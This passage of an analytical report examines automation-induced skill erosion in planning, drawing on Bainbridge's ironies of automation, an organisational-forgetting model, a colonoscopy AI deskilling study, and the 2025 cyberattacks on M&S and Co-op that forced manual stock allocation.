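Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, and they were recalling habits from years before. The study had no comparison firm that had kept its program. Four people at two other accounting firms found the researchers' model convincing, but that is evidence that the story sounds familiar, not that the causes work as the model describes. Complacency is the least supported part of the model, because an accountant who ignores the explanations of a program that is always right may simply be using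 their time well. The evidence for skill erosion is stronger, because the missing entries and the need for consultants do not depend on anyone's memory of an attitude.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London had described much of this problem decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can specify. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and with taking over when something goes wrong. Those are the hardest parts of the job, and the operator no longer gets practice from doing the easy parts.

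A practised operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few small adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only been watching for a long time may have become a novice again. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from the last correction. A planner who raises an order every morning because the first increase has not arrived yet makes the same sort of mistake.

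The argument applies to knowledge as well as manual skill. People recall best what they use often, and they understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. They forget most of what they are taught in a classroom if they don't practice it, which fits Amy's experience of the training sessions. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant, and some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. A planner who takes over from software has to find out which deliveries are late and which promotions are running before making good decisions.

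Watching the software is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer uses more information than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

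Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants at the time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Both generations worked in the same office at AccComp. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Few managers would find that spending easy to justify.

Bainbridge suggested simulators and a short period of manual control in every shift as remedies. Operators at one plant had apparently found their own remedy, which was to switch the process to manual at night unless a manager was there to stop them.

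### How fast experience fades

Bainbridge gives reasons to expect skills to fade but no rate. Economists have a simple way of describing one. They treat a firm's experience as a stock, which grows when people do the work and shrinks when they forget or leave. This shrinkage is known as organisational forgetting, and Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, examined it in aircraft production. The basic equation is:

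experience next month = share kept × experience this month + practice this month

Suppose a planning team keeps 96% of its experience from one month to the next. If it stops ordering altogether, it will have 61% of its experience left after a year (0.96¹²) and about 9% after five years (0.96⁶⁰). Most firms that delegate ordering leave some exceptions to their planners, so the table also shows how much experience remains if a team that had been working steadily keeps 5% or 20% of its former practice.

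| Time since delegation | No practice | 5% of former practice | 20% of former practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| 2 years | 38% | 41% | 50% |
| 5 years | 9% | 13% | 27% |
| 7 years | 3% | 8% | 23% |

In the long run, a team that keeps 5% of its practice ends up with 5% of its original experience. During the first year, it is hardly better off than a team that has stopped practicing. This assumes that planners learn the same amount from every decision. They may learn more from exceptions than from routine orders, though planners who have forgotten the routine may struggle to learn from exceptions.

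A team with 9% of its experience is not 91% worse at the job, because the first orders a planner places teach far more than the ten-thousandth. Economists often assume that each doubling of experience cuts the time per unit by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 20%, then:

time per order = original time × (share of experience left)^(−0.32)

The staffing example at the start of this report assumed one minute per order, so 10,000 orders a day needed 21 people. A team that retained 61% of its experience would need 1.17 minutes per order. If it retained only 9%, it would need 2.2 minutes, and the firm would need 46 people instead of 21. A team that had kept up a fifth of its practice would need about 1.5 minutes after five years, or 32 people. The firm would need these extra people during a crisis, when it is hard to hire.

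The same equations suggest that the worst of the slowdown would pass fairly quickly. After six months of full-time ordering, the out-of-practice team would be down from 2.2 minutes to 1.5. Recovery would probably be even faster, because people probably relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it. A parts dealer might get through six bad months, but a grocer selling fresh food would have lost a great deal of money by then.

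All of this depends on the assumed rate. If the team kept 99% of its experience each month, it would still have 89% after one year and 55% after five. A rate estimated from building aircraft also may not hold for ordering vegetables, which is very different work. The equations show that it matters how much practice remains and for how long, but they cannot predict how any particular firm's planners would perform.

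### Three months with AI in Polish clinics

Measuring a change in skill requires a record of how well people worked unaided, both before and after they started using help. Such records exist for some doctors who perform colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

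Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared these rates at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. For a separate trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

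The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to overreliance on AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The days on which AI was used were random, but the date it was introduced was not, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. A comparison with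 clinics that never received the AI would have helped. The researchers also did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters more for the patient, did not change.

There is also evidence against skill loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings reassuring.

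The speed of the Polish decline is hard to explain by forgetting. At a retention rate of 96% a month, doctors who stopped work entirely would still have 88% of their experience after three months. These doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average and still did almost half of their examinations without AI, yet their detection rate fell by about a fifth. If AI was the cause, it probably affected how carefully they searched the screen more than their underlying ability. That would be better news for a firm, since attention may come back sooner than knowledge, but it would also mean that regular practice doesn't guarantee steady performance.

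### From accountants to planners

None of these people ordered stock for a living, so applying the findings to supply chains is a matter of judgement.

Supply chain planning most closely resembles the firm's case in the steps that software hides. Besides applying the order-up-to rule, a planning system may round orders up to full cases, order early before a public holiday and leave last month's promotion out of the forecast. If a supplier ships in cases of 24, the order for 249 units in the first worked example must be rounded up to 264. A planner who learned the job by supervising the software may not know about these adjustments until a supplier rejects an order. Planners at a firm that discourages overrides, as Amazon did, have even less reason to learn about them.

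The biggest difference is that planners usually get faster and more frequent feedback than accountants. AccComp's missing entries went unnoticed for months because nothing in the daily work depended on them. If a planner orders too little milk, the shelf is empty within days. A planner who returns to manual ordering will therefore get many more corrections in a month than an accountant gets from a year of tax reports, and should relearn faster. Slow-selling and durable products are exceptions. A planner learns very little from a car part that sells once a year, and surplus durable goods can sit in a warehouse for months before anyone minds.

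Sales figures do little to keep planners skilled while the software does the ordering. A planner who sees an empty shelf learns something about the software's decision, but learns about their own judgement only if they chose a quantity first.

Supply chain planning mistakes are also harder to undo than AccComp's. AccComp could correct last year's reports, at some expense and embarrassment, but a shop that failed to order bread on Tuesday cannot sell it on Wednesday.

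Staff turnover could make skill loss much worse among planners, because a team can lose the ability to order by hand even if no individual forgets anything. At AccComp, the accountant with the most fixed-asset experience had been there for 15 years and the team leader for nine, so the firm still had people who remembered the old way when it needed them. If a fifth of a planning team leaves every year, only 21% of the original members will remain after seven years. Their replacements will have joined a job in which software does the ordering, as Amy did.

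Practice can be cheaper for planners than for accountants or plant operators. Joona Ruissalo, one of the AccComp researchers, suggests workshops on unusual cases, training environments without automation, and audits in which staff have to justify an output, in an interview (Athow, 2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*). A firm could easily build the training environment from a few years of sales records. The study of the online grocer tested ordering rules on the grocer's past demand, and a firm could test its planners the same way without risking real stock. Planners would not be able to telephone suppliers, but they would have to commit to a quantity and see what happened.

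AccComp also returned to manual work under easy conditions. It chose the date, its staff could still open the old program to see how it had handled past cases, and the vendor was available to fix the worst mistakes. A retailer that loses its systems to a cyberattack can't choose the date and may have no old records to consult.

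## Marks and Spencer in 2025: allocating stock by hand

Marks & Spencer (M&S), a British food and clothing retailer with about 1,000 shops, lost the use of much of its software over the Easter weekend of 2025. Intruders entered its systems on 17 April. Staff noticed on the afternoon of 19 April, and managers held their first crisis meeting at ten that night. In July the chairman, Archie Norman, and two colleagues answered questions about the intrusion from Parliament's Business and Trade Sub-Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

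M&S itself shut down most of the systems that went offline, to protect them. Its corporate affairs director told the committee that more than half of the company's systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack. But M&S had to disconnect its warehouse management systems, so it stopped taking online orders. The shops stayed open. To keep them supplied, staff switched to manual forecasting, ordering and replenishment, according to M&S's *Interim Results for the 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025).

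M&S is a better test than the brewer Asahi of whether firms can take planning back, because people at M&S took over the planning itself, for months, in a business that sells fresh food.

### Sending out stock without the usual systems

Allocation is deciding how much of the stock at a depot each shop gets. The order-up-to rule applies here too, with the depot as the supplier. In a results presentation transcribed in MarketBeat's *Marks and Spencer Group H1 25/26 Earnings Report* (2025), chief financial officer Alison Dolan said M&S had to restock its shops manually, without the systems it normally uses to manage waste and stock loss. Planners therefore probably had no reliable figures for what each shop had left.

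Suppose two shops each expect to sell 100 chilled meals a day and want to open with 120. On Monday both do. Shop A sells 70 and shop B sells out. On Tuesday, customers want 110 meals in each shop. Whether each shop runs short or has meals left over depends on what the depot sends overnight.

| The depot sends | Shop A opens with | Shop B opens with | Meals unsold on Tuesday | Customers turned away |
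|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to A and 120 to B, using stock records | 120 | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 to each, without records | 150 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 120 to each, without records | 170 | 120 | 70 | 0 |

A planner who cannot see the stock can guarantee full shelves only by supplying every shop as if it had sold out. In the example, this leaves 50 surplus meals.

M&S seems to have made broadly that choice. In the same presentation, chief executive Stuart Machin said that staff had "manually pushed and allocated stock to our stores". He accepted that this had increased waste but thought it was right for customers.

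He was not obviously right if we count only a single day's profit. If a meal costs £2.50 and sells for £4, a missed sale loses £1.50 and an unsold meal loses £2.50, so an extra meal is worth sending only if its chance of selling is above 62.5%. But customers who find empty shelves for several weeks may start shopping elsewhere, and M&S also wanted to protect its suppliers, who would have suffered if it had cut orders.

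Food sales grew by 7.8% in the half-year to September, so most customers evidently kept coming. But some shops had empty shelves by 30 April, according to the BBC's *M&S profits almost wiped out after cyber hack hit sales*, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the attack had reduced food availability.

Shop staff could still count what was on the shelves, but if a shop stocked 2,000 short-life products and each took ten seconds to count, the job would take about five and a half hours a day. A thousand shops would produce two million figures daily, and somebody would have to turn them into allocations before the lorries left. Even the company's most experienced planner could not have done that with a spreadsheet. At least part of the problem was therefore probably missing data, which more practice would not have solved.

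Norman told the committee that shop staff had to work extra hours and in ways they had not used for 30 years. If that is literally true, most of them had never worked that way before and had no old skill to recover. Planners at head office were probably better prepared, because M&S finished introducing its forecasting, ordering and allocation system for food only in 2024/25, and many of them would have remembered working without it. Nobody measured how well either group performed, so M&S is weak evidence about skill erosion.

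### What manual allocation cost in Food

M&S reports results for Food separately from Fashion, Home & Beauty. The table combines M&S's interim figures with those in its *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026). The October to March figures for 2024/25 are the full-year figures minus the first-half figures.

| Adjusted operating profit | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
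| Food, April to September | £216.4m | £89.1m | −£127.3m |
| Food, October to March | £275.4m | £355.4m | +£80.0m |
| Food, full year | £491.8m | £444.5m | −£47.3m |
| Fashion, Home & Beauty, April to September | £243.4m | £46.1m | −£197.3m |
| Fashion, Home & Beauty, October to March | £234.6m | £167.3m | −£67.3m |
| Fashion, Home & Beauty, full year | £478.0m | £213.4m | −£264.6m |

These profits exclude the direct costs of responding to the attack, and M&S recorded its insurance money centrally instead of crediting it to either division.

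Food sales rose 7.0% over the year, but profit fell 9.6%. All of the fall came in the first half, when the division's operating margin dropped from 5.1% of sales to 2.0%. M&S attributes this largely to waste, missing stock and markdowns (price cuts to clear goods) caused by manual allocation.

Dolan put the attack's effect on trading profit at £324m, of which £127m was in Food and about £200m in Fashion, Home & Beauty. These amounts are almost exactly the first-half profit falls in the table. M&S therefore seems to have assumed that without the attack each division would have earned the same profit as the year before. That is a crude assumption for a food business growing by 7.8%.

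Gross margin, the part of sales left after paying for the goods, gives a more direct estimate because wasted food reduces it immediately. In Food it fell by 3.5% of sales, or about £159m. A new packaging levy accounts for £24.5m of that, leaving £134m, or about 3% of sales. Waste was close to normal again during September, so manual allocation lasted about 21 weeks and cost roughly £6m a week.

Even this estimate is rough, because M&S was also cutting the prices of everyday products, which lowers gross margin whether or not anything goes to waste. The figure also leaves out the cost of extra manual work in the depots, which M&S counts under logistics. Operating profit hides some of the damage because M&S set aside less for staff bonuses, which reduced central costs by 0.8% of sales, or about £36m.

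The £134m cost also reflects M&S having to improvise its return to manual allocation, probably with some of the data missing. A firm with recent stock records and a rehearsed procedure would presumably waste less. But M&S was fortunate in its finances. Norman thought a similar attack would have been far more dangerous when he joined, because the company then had £2 billion of debt and less than half the profit. The cost was 3% of sales, which is more than half of Food's usual margin, and a grocer that normally earns 2% could not pay it for long.

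Dolan said that Food lost about £30m more than M&S had expected because the systems took longer to restore. At £6m a week, that is about five more weeks of manual work.

### Insurance and direct costs

In May 2025 M&S estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by about £300m before insurance and other savings, close to the £324m it later reported. It also spent £131.3m on the response over the full year, including £109.3m on restoring systems and most of the rest on legal and professional advice. In the first half alone, it spent £83m on people to replace outsourced technology teams whose access it had cut off.

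Insurers paid M&S £100m, about 22% of the trading loss and direct costs combined, even though the company had doubled its cover the year before and rearranged the policy to pay out in a catastrophe. The payout also makes the group's headline profit look better than its underlying performance. Adjusted profit before tax fell from £881.1m to £671.4m, and the lower figure includes the insurance money but excludes the £131.3m of direct costs.

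### Why the clothing figures are harder to read

Fashion, Home & Beauty lost more profit than Food, but much of the loss was unrelated to how people allocated stock. M&S took no online orders for six to seven weeks, and the division normally makes about a third of its sales online. Norman told the committee that each week offline cost roughly £10m in profit.

M&S reports enough detail to roughly separate the results of its shops from those of its online business. In the first half, the shops made an operating profit of £142m and the online business lost £96m. The shops' sales had fallen by 3.4% and their margin by 3.6 percentage points, to 10.8%, which implies a profit of about £196m a year earlier. The shops therefore account for about £54m of the £197m fall in operating profit, and the online business for the other £143m.

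The £54m is still a poor measure of the effect of manual allocation. Fewer people visited the shops because they could not collect online orders there, and wages and payroll taxes had risen. M&S also paid for a temporary, manually run warehouse.

Clothing mistakes also take longer to show up, because a surplus summer dress can hang in a warehouse until the end-of-season sale, while a surplus sandwich is thrown away within days. The division's profit was still £67.3m lower in the second half, after M&S had restored its systems, and the company blames this mainly on clearing seasonal stock left over from the disruption. Badly timed deliveries had similarly added to Target's surplus in 2022.

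### How long each part took to recover

| Activity | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sales in shops | Continued throughout |
| Online home delivery | Stopped in late April 2025, resumed in June |
| Collection of online orders in shops | Resumed in early August 2025 |
| Waste in Food | Close to normal during September 2025 |
| Warehouse and replenishment systems for clothing | Restored by early November 2025 |
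| Availability of clothing | Still affecting sales in the half-year to September 2026 |

M&S switched to manual work quickly but took much longer to return to software. It had to rebuild its systems without letting the intruders back in, and Norman told the committee that people wrongly imagine this is like changing a fuse. At first the company allowed no remote work, so everyone working on the systems had to be in a protected data centre. The manual fallback had to last for months, which takes far more people and better procedures than a weekend's disruption.

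Managers were also too optimistic. In July Norman hoped that customers would notice no difference by the end of the month. In the November presentation that MarketBeat transcribed, he was very confident that M&S would fully recover by the end of the financial year in March. When that date came, M&S reported that the "long tail impact" of the attack was still limiting clothing availability, though the effect was fading.

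It had not disappeared by autumn. *Marks & Spencer bounces back from cyber strike by doubling H1 profits* (Crux, 2026) reports that the division's like-for-like sales, which exclude the effect of opening and closing shops, rose by 17.3% in the half-year to 26 September 2026. But the division's revenue and profit were lower than two years earlier, which M&S attributed to the cyberattack's after-effects on availability and to a long spell of summer heat that kept people out of the shops. Group profit before tax was £403.2m, down from £413.1m in the same half of 2024. *M&S Profit Rebounds from Cyberattack but Clothing Drags on Recovery* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) and *Marks & Spencer not yet fully recovered from cyberattack* (Van Rompaey, 2026) both identify clothing as the weak point.

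M&S has an obvious interest in blaming the attack and the weather for weak clothing sales, but the attack could plausibly have affected sales more than a year later. Forecasts for one summer usually start from the previous summer's sales. In 2025 the website was closed for part of the season and shops were short of stock, so the sales records understate demand. Planners who relied on them would have bought too little for 2026. M&S has not said whether this happened. If it did, the attack left planners with misleading data for a second year, even though the software was running again.

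### Running a shop on pen and paper

Nick Folland, the company's general counsel, told the committee that other firms should "make sure that you can run your business on pen and paper" for as long as their systems are down. Norman agreed. He said that banks keep multiple backups, with perhaps three times the computing capacity they need, because they must not fail. He thought a retailer could not afford that and had to improvise, and he remembered when shops used clipboards to record who was at work. Managers from the Co-op, a rival grocer attacked the same spring, took a different view of fallbacks.

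Accounts differ on whether M&S had prepared to work on paper. In May 2025 Sky News quoted an unnamed insider who claimed that the company had no business continuity plan for a cyberattack, though one employee may not have known about a plan. Norman told the committee that M&S had run simulations the year before, but that they were nothing like the real event. Both accounts could be true, because a simulation for directors may cover whom to phone and what to tell the press but not how to divide chilled meals among 1,000 shops.

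Folland's advice is sound for tasks such as recording hours or phoning an order to a supplier, but it does not help much with allocation. In the example of the two shops, a planner with paper but no stock figures still has to choose between wasting meals and turning customers away.

If a firm kept a copy of each shop's sales history where an intruder could not reach it, planners could at least send each shop a sensible share of stock. Stock counts go out of date within a day, but a shop that sold twice as much as its neighbour in March will probably still do so in May. For fresh food, planners could also use daily counts of a few dozen of the products most often thrown away, which would take minutes rather than the hours needed for a full count.

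### More software and an automated warehouse

M&S treated manual planning as temporary. It restored its planning software as soon as it safely could, and in November 2025 it announced that it had "fast tracked" a new planning platform for Fashion, Home & Beauty. After six months of planning by hand, managers evidently wanted no less software than before. The attack was only part of the reason for the project, because M&S already wanted to modernise, and the recovery work had delayed some of its other technology plans.

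According to M&S, the platform helps its buyers order seasonal clothes with shorter lead times, so they should have less to forecast. M&S has not said whether the platform will only advise buyers or place orders by default, so it is unclear how much of the ordering they will delegate to it. More generally, the company says it uses AI selectively, for example to set prices and reduce waste.

It also bought a 437,000-square-foot automated distribution centre in Lichfield, which it expects to start shipping customers' orders in 2027. For food, it is building a £340m national distribution centre in Daventry that will also use automation and should open in 2029.

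These purchases automate physical work, so they don't count as delegation, but they can still make it harder to return to manual work. People can walk along ordinary shelves with a paper list, but they may not be able to reach a box in an automated warehouse when its control software is off. In July 2025, almost three months after the attack, M&S was still waiting to bring its large automated centre at Castle Donington back into use. When Lichfield opens, M&S will depend on such buildings for more of its clothing sales, and it may need more temporary space if they stop working.

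Norman expected the new supply chain systems to be more resilient and more effective than the old ones. That may well be right, since old, closely connected systems had made M&S harder to defend. Better defences make a successful attack less likely, but they do not help staff allocate stock by hand after one. Practice days and printed instructions cost too little to stand out in a £740m capital budget, so outsiders cannot tell from M&S's spending plans whether it has followed its own advice.

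## Co-op in 2025: paper procedures or a standby system

On Friday 25 April 2025, six days after M&S discovered it had been attacked, intruders entered the systems of the Co-op, a British grocer owned by its members. Co-op detected them within minutes and was ordering through its usual software again by mid-May, while M&S allocated food by hand for about five months. Yet Co-op's technology chief had less confidence in paper procedures afterwards than M&S's managers did.

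### What Co-op switched off

Rob Elsey, Co-op's chief digital information officer, and Dominic Kendal-Ward, its general counsel, described the attack to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee in July. The intruders had impersonated an employee and answered enough security questions to get that person's account reset. Over the first weekend Co-op restricted remote access. The following Thursday, software inside the network began trying to contact an attacker's website, probably to download ransomware. Elsey's team cut all communication in that zone of the network, kept the block in place for about a week and rebuilt roughly 40 key pieces of equipment.

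The zone contained back-office systems, including the one that sends orders to suppliers. Co-op therefore stopped its own ordering to prevent something worse.

Tills, payments and the online shop ran on separate parts of the network, and both men said that these systems had kept working. But The Grocer reported that contactless payments failed at nearly one in ten shops. It also reported that the website, which still relied on the depots for goods, showed widespread shortages of fresh and chilled food.

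The separation helped most in wholesale. Co-op also supplies independent shops under the Nisa name through depots with their own ordering system, and it told suppliers that four of these depots were operating as normal. *Co-op updates on recovery after cyber attack forced empty shelves* (Sillars, 2025) nevertheless included Nisa among the chains with shortages. According to Co-op's *Half-year Report* (2025), the wholesale network delivered about 350,000 cases to 209 shops belonging to independent co-operative societies, which normally get most of their products through a joint buying arrangement with Co-op. In effect, the group already owned a second ordering system, although it was not built as a fallback.

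### Ordering by emailed spreadsheet

Elsey said that Co-op used its continuity plans for two weeks. Co-op's notices to suppliers show that manual ordering lasted for ten of those days, from 3 to 12 May.

Co-op placed its manual orders by email rather than on paper, sending each order as an Excel file and the password separately. It ordered only a minimum range of the products customers needed most, from a list of suppliers that grew daily, and asked all other suppliers not to deliver. For long-life goods, planners used one standard lead time for all products and ordered only full pallets.

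These shortcuts eliminated a great many decisions. If a pallet holds 400 units, the order for 249 in the first worked example becomes 400, which adds a day and a half of stock. That hardly matters for tinned beans, but it would be costly for salad, which spoils quickly.

The depots were probably a tighter bottleneck than the planners. They had also gone back to manual work, and on 12 May shop staff said that deliveries from the large depots were well below 20% of normal, according to The Record's *Fears 'hackers still in the system' leave Co-op shelves running empty* (2025). Meat, milk and eggs took priority, while fruit, vegetables and tins ran short. Co-op reported in its results that manual processing restricted volume. It did not mention planners choosing the wrong quantities, so the case provides little evidence about skill erosion.

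### Why the islands came first

Most customers who found an empty Co-op could walk to another supermarket, but some Scottish islands had no other. In Portree, on Skye, the shop rationed milk before running out, and a guest-house owner on South Uist drove 30 miles to find some, according to the BBC's *Co-op cyber attack leaves island shop shelves empty*. Co-op calls its shops in such places lifeline stores. Its operations director told a Skye resident that these stores had priority because Co-op was the only food retailer there, SLR's *Co-op cyber attack wreaks havoc on Scottish islands* reported.

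Co-op promised that from 12 May its 12 most remote shops would receive treble the available volume and another 20 would receive double (BBC, *'Get the people fed' say islanders hit by Co-op cyber attack*). If the depots were shipping 20% of normal volume and dividing it evenly, treble volume would have been only 60% of a shop's usual delivery.

A commentator at Loughborough University pointed out that this priority left other shops short, but the effect must have been small. Co-op had about 2,340 food shops, and if they were all the same size, trebling supplies to 12 and doubling them to 20 would leave each of the others with about 2% less. A measure that took so little from other shops could have started on the first day, but Co-op didn't start it until ten days after shutting down its ordering system. One Islay resident complained that nobody could decide to send food over.

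### What the disruption cost

Co-op estimates that the attack cut revenue by £206m and operating profit by £80m in the half-year to 5 July 2025. The profit figure consists of £60m in lost margin and £20m in one-off costs, which include £7m of lost stock and £6m of waste.

The food shops lost £163m of revenue, a little more than a normal week's sales, and £53m of margin. At their usual gross margin of about 30%, the missing sales would account for about £50m of the lost margin. Co-op therefore seems to have lost money mainly because it sent its shops too little food, whereas M&S kept sending food and threw more of it away.

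Co-op measured these losses against its last forecast before the attack, adjusted for the weather. That is a better baseline than the previous year's profit, though an optimistic forecast would exaggerate the damage. Co-op (2026) put the unaudited losses for the whole of 2025 at £285m of revenue and £107m of profit. So more than a quarter of the lost revenue came after early July, by which time the ordering system had been back for seven weeks. Co-op attributes this to customers who had got used to shopping elsewhere. It had chosen not to insure specifically against such an attack and expected no significant payout.

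### What a rehearsal has to cover

Asked whether the paper back-ups had been ready, Kendal-Ward replied, "They were there, but it is about how often you test them". He did not say how often Co-op had tested them. The leadership team had rehearsed this exact scenario, and Co-op paid outside firms to simulate intrusions. He thought the most valuable preparation had been settling how people would make decisions under pressure, because nobody can predict which system will fail.

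That is true of a board, but a planner also needs to know what to type into the spreadsheet. A firm can also set its priorities in advance. It could keep a printed list of its lifeline shops, with the multiple of normal supply each should get and the name of the person who can put the list into effect at a weekend.

Setting quantities is harder. Suppose the depots can ship 20% of normal volume. A shop that usually gets two cases of a product would be due 0.4 of a case, which a depot can't send without splitting a case. Planners therefore have to cut the range of products instead of shrinking every order, and they should draw up the shorter list before an emergency. In a drill, they could use an old sales report to set quantities for the products on that list, then compare them with what customers went on to buy.

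The orders then have to reach suppliers. Co-op's fallback relied on email, but according to the message The Grocer saw, many brands had blocked Co-op's emails and disconnected their systems from it as a precaution. A drill confined to head office would never reveal this problem, but it might show up if the firm sent test orders to a few dozen suppliers through a channel they have agreed to trust during an attack.

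Firms can easily forget to rehearse the return to software. Hood (2025) explained the restart to suppliers in *A message from Matt Hood, Managing Director of Co-op Food*. Electronic invoices sent during the manual period had probably not arrived, so suppliers had to resend them. Manual orders still needed spreadsheet invoices. New products, promotions and price changes that suppliers had entered since 2 May had not reached the ordering system.

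Unrecorded orders are especially dangerous because the order-up-to rule subtracts stock already on its way, so the software reorders any incoming stock that is missing from its records. In the first worked example, the shop has 250 units on hand and on order. If 150 of those are on a manual order that nobody has entered, the software counts only 100 and orders 399 units instead of 249. Co-op did not report this error, but it warned suppliers to expect volatile orders, with some products appearing or vanishing unpredictably, and said it could not yet provide accurate forecasts. Retail Gazette's *Co-op stock levels on track for recovery following cyber attack* adds that Co-op told suppliers to expect inflated volumes while it refilled its shelves.

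Some firms do hold regular drills. The food wholesaler Bidfood runs an annual disaster recovery trial of all its IT applications, and the 2025 trial lasted 12 hours overnight, according to a customer notice in Indicater's *Bidfood Orders* (2025). It happened to fall on 10 May, during Co-op's disruption. Customers could place orders as usual for most of the trial, so it probably tested whether the computers could be recovered much more than whether staff could work without them.

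### The case for paper and the case for a second system

M&S's general counsel told the committee that firms should be able to run on pen and paper. About an hour later, Elsey told it that relying on paper was "unsustainable" in a modern society. He wanted firms to have standby systems, built differently from their main ones and cut off from the main network, that they could switch on in a crisis to keep core services running. Co-op was already considering this for critical processes.

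| | Manual procedures | Standby system |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of decisions | a short range of products, or rough rules for a longer one | potentially the full range |
| Cost | low in quiet years, high in use | high every year, lower in use |
| Skill needed | planners who can set quantities | technicians who can start and maintain it |
| Failures covered | loss of any or all software, if printed data survive | loss of the main system, if the data are sound |

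Volume is the strongest argument for Elsey's position. Suppose a grocer reduces its range to 300 products and orders them daily for ten depots. Seven planners could set those 3,000 quantities if each took a minute. Dividing the same products among 2,340 shops requires about 700,000 quantities. People can do that only with a crude formula, such as giving every shop a fixed share. Once they put the formula into a spreadsheet, they have a very small standby system, and Co-op's emailed orders were already partway to being one.

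The wholesale arm also supports Elsey's view, since its separate system was already running and could take on extra shops at short notice. But its capacity was limited, and sales to the other co-operatives still fell by 5.1% in the half-year.

A standby system has to be separate from the main one, but it needs yesterday's sales and stock figures to produce sensible orders, and a connection that delivers them might also let an intruder in. A firm can reduce the risk by copying a limited set of figures across once a day. If it cuts the link completely, the standby will start with old data, and planners will face much the same problem as they would with printed records.

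Fresh data can also be wrong. *Forecasting & ORdering*, an undated Co-op notice to fresh-food suppliers, describes a Saturday night when sales from the shops failed to reach the ordering system. Without those sales, the system's records showed more stock than the shops had, so it cut Sunday's orders by an average of 23.6%. Once the missing sales came through, it ordered extra to refill the shops, and Monday's orders were 21.6% above a normal Monday's. A standby system that received the same sales feed would have made the same mistake, and one that used the same forecasting method would repeat the main system's errors during an event like the first lockdown. A planner who knows roughly what a Sunday order looks like might notice that the orders were too low.

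People found and fixed the fault by 6 a.m., too late for Sunday's orders. Co-op considered regenerating them but decided the delay would cause more disruption than the shortfall. Human judgement was useful, but only within the time the delivery schedule allowed.

A standby system keeps goods moving but gives no one practice at planning. It may even speed up the loss of planning skills, because managers with a second system can more easily justify employing fewer planners. Elsey is probably right that paper alone is not enough for a grocer with thousands of shops, but the firm would still need some people who can tell when both systems are wrong.

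Official advice leans towards manual procedures but does not rule out a standby system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises keeping plans on paper, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, drawing on the British incidents, recommends manual processes for critical operations, along with offline backups and recovery drills. Katharina Sommer of the security company NCC Group told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that going back to pen and paper was one resilient solution, though it would reduce productivity.

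The law gives firms less reason to follow this advice than it could. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the national centre, told the committee that British law encourages every organisation to protect personal data from theft but not to prevent disruption to its services. His example was Ireland's health service, where an attack in 2021 stopped the scheduling of vital appointments. The disruption broke no rule, but the release of some patients' data four days later did. Martin also doubted that any single food company is critical to the country. He may be right, but the Co-op was critical to Islay.

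### When the software belongs to another firm

Co-op could at least decide when to shut down its systems and which to restore first. Customers of Blue Yonder, an American company that sells planning and warehouse software, had no such choice on 21 November 2024, when ransomware hit the systems it hosts for them. Its customers include 76 of the world's 100 largest retailers, according to GBHackers. Warehouse Automation's *Blue Yonder Ransomware Attack Disrupts UK Supply Chains* (2024) reported that Blue Yonder told customers the day after the attack that it had no timeline for restoring service.

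The British supermarket chain Morrisons lost the software that runs its warehouses for fresh food and bread. Its logistics director, Ross Eggleton, wrote that 21 warehouses at seven sites were down, with a million cases on the floor and another half million on suppliers' lorries waiting outside (Logistics Matters' *Morrisons group director for logistics on the firm's ransomware comeback* (2024)). Eggleton said there had been "no contingency", but a spokesperson had said at the time that Morrisons was operating on its back-up systems (Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024)). Perhaps staff improvised the back-up after the failure.

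Morrisons had the goods in the building, but nobody could see what was there. Chief executive Rami Baitieh said that this lasted four days and that the company found a workaround very quickly, but availability fell significantly and had not fully recovered by 29 January, LBC (2025) reported. The outage also hurt Christmas sales, according to Reuters' *UK's Morrisons says cyber attack at technology provider dented Christmas sales* (2025). The shortages also had other causes. Better Retailing reports that franchise owners had been complaining about supply since before September 2024, and one of them blamed poor forecasting.

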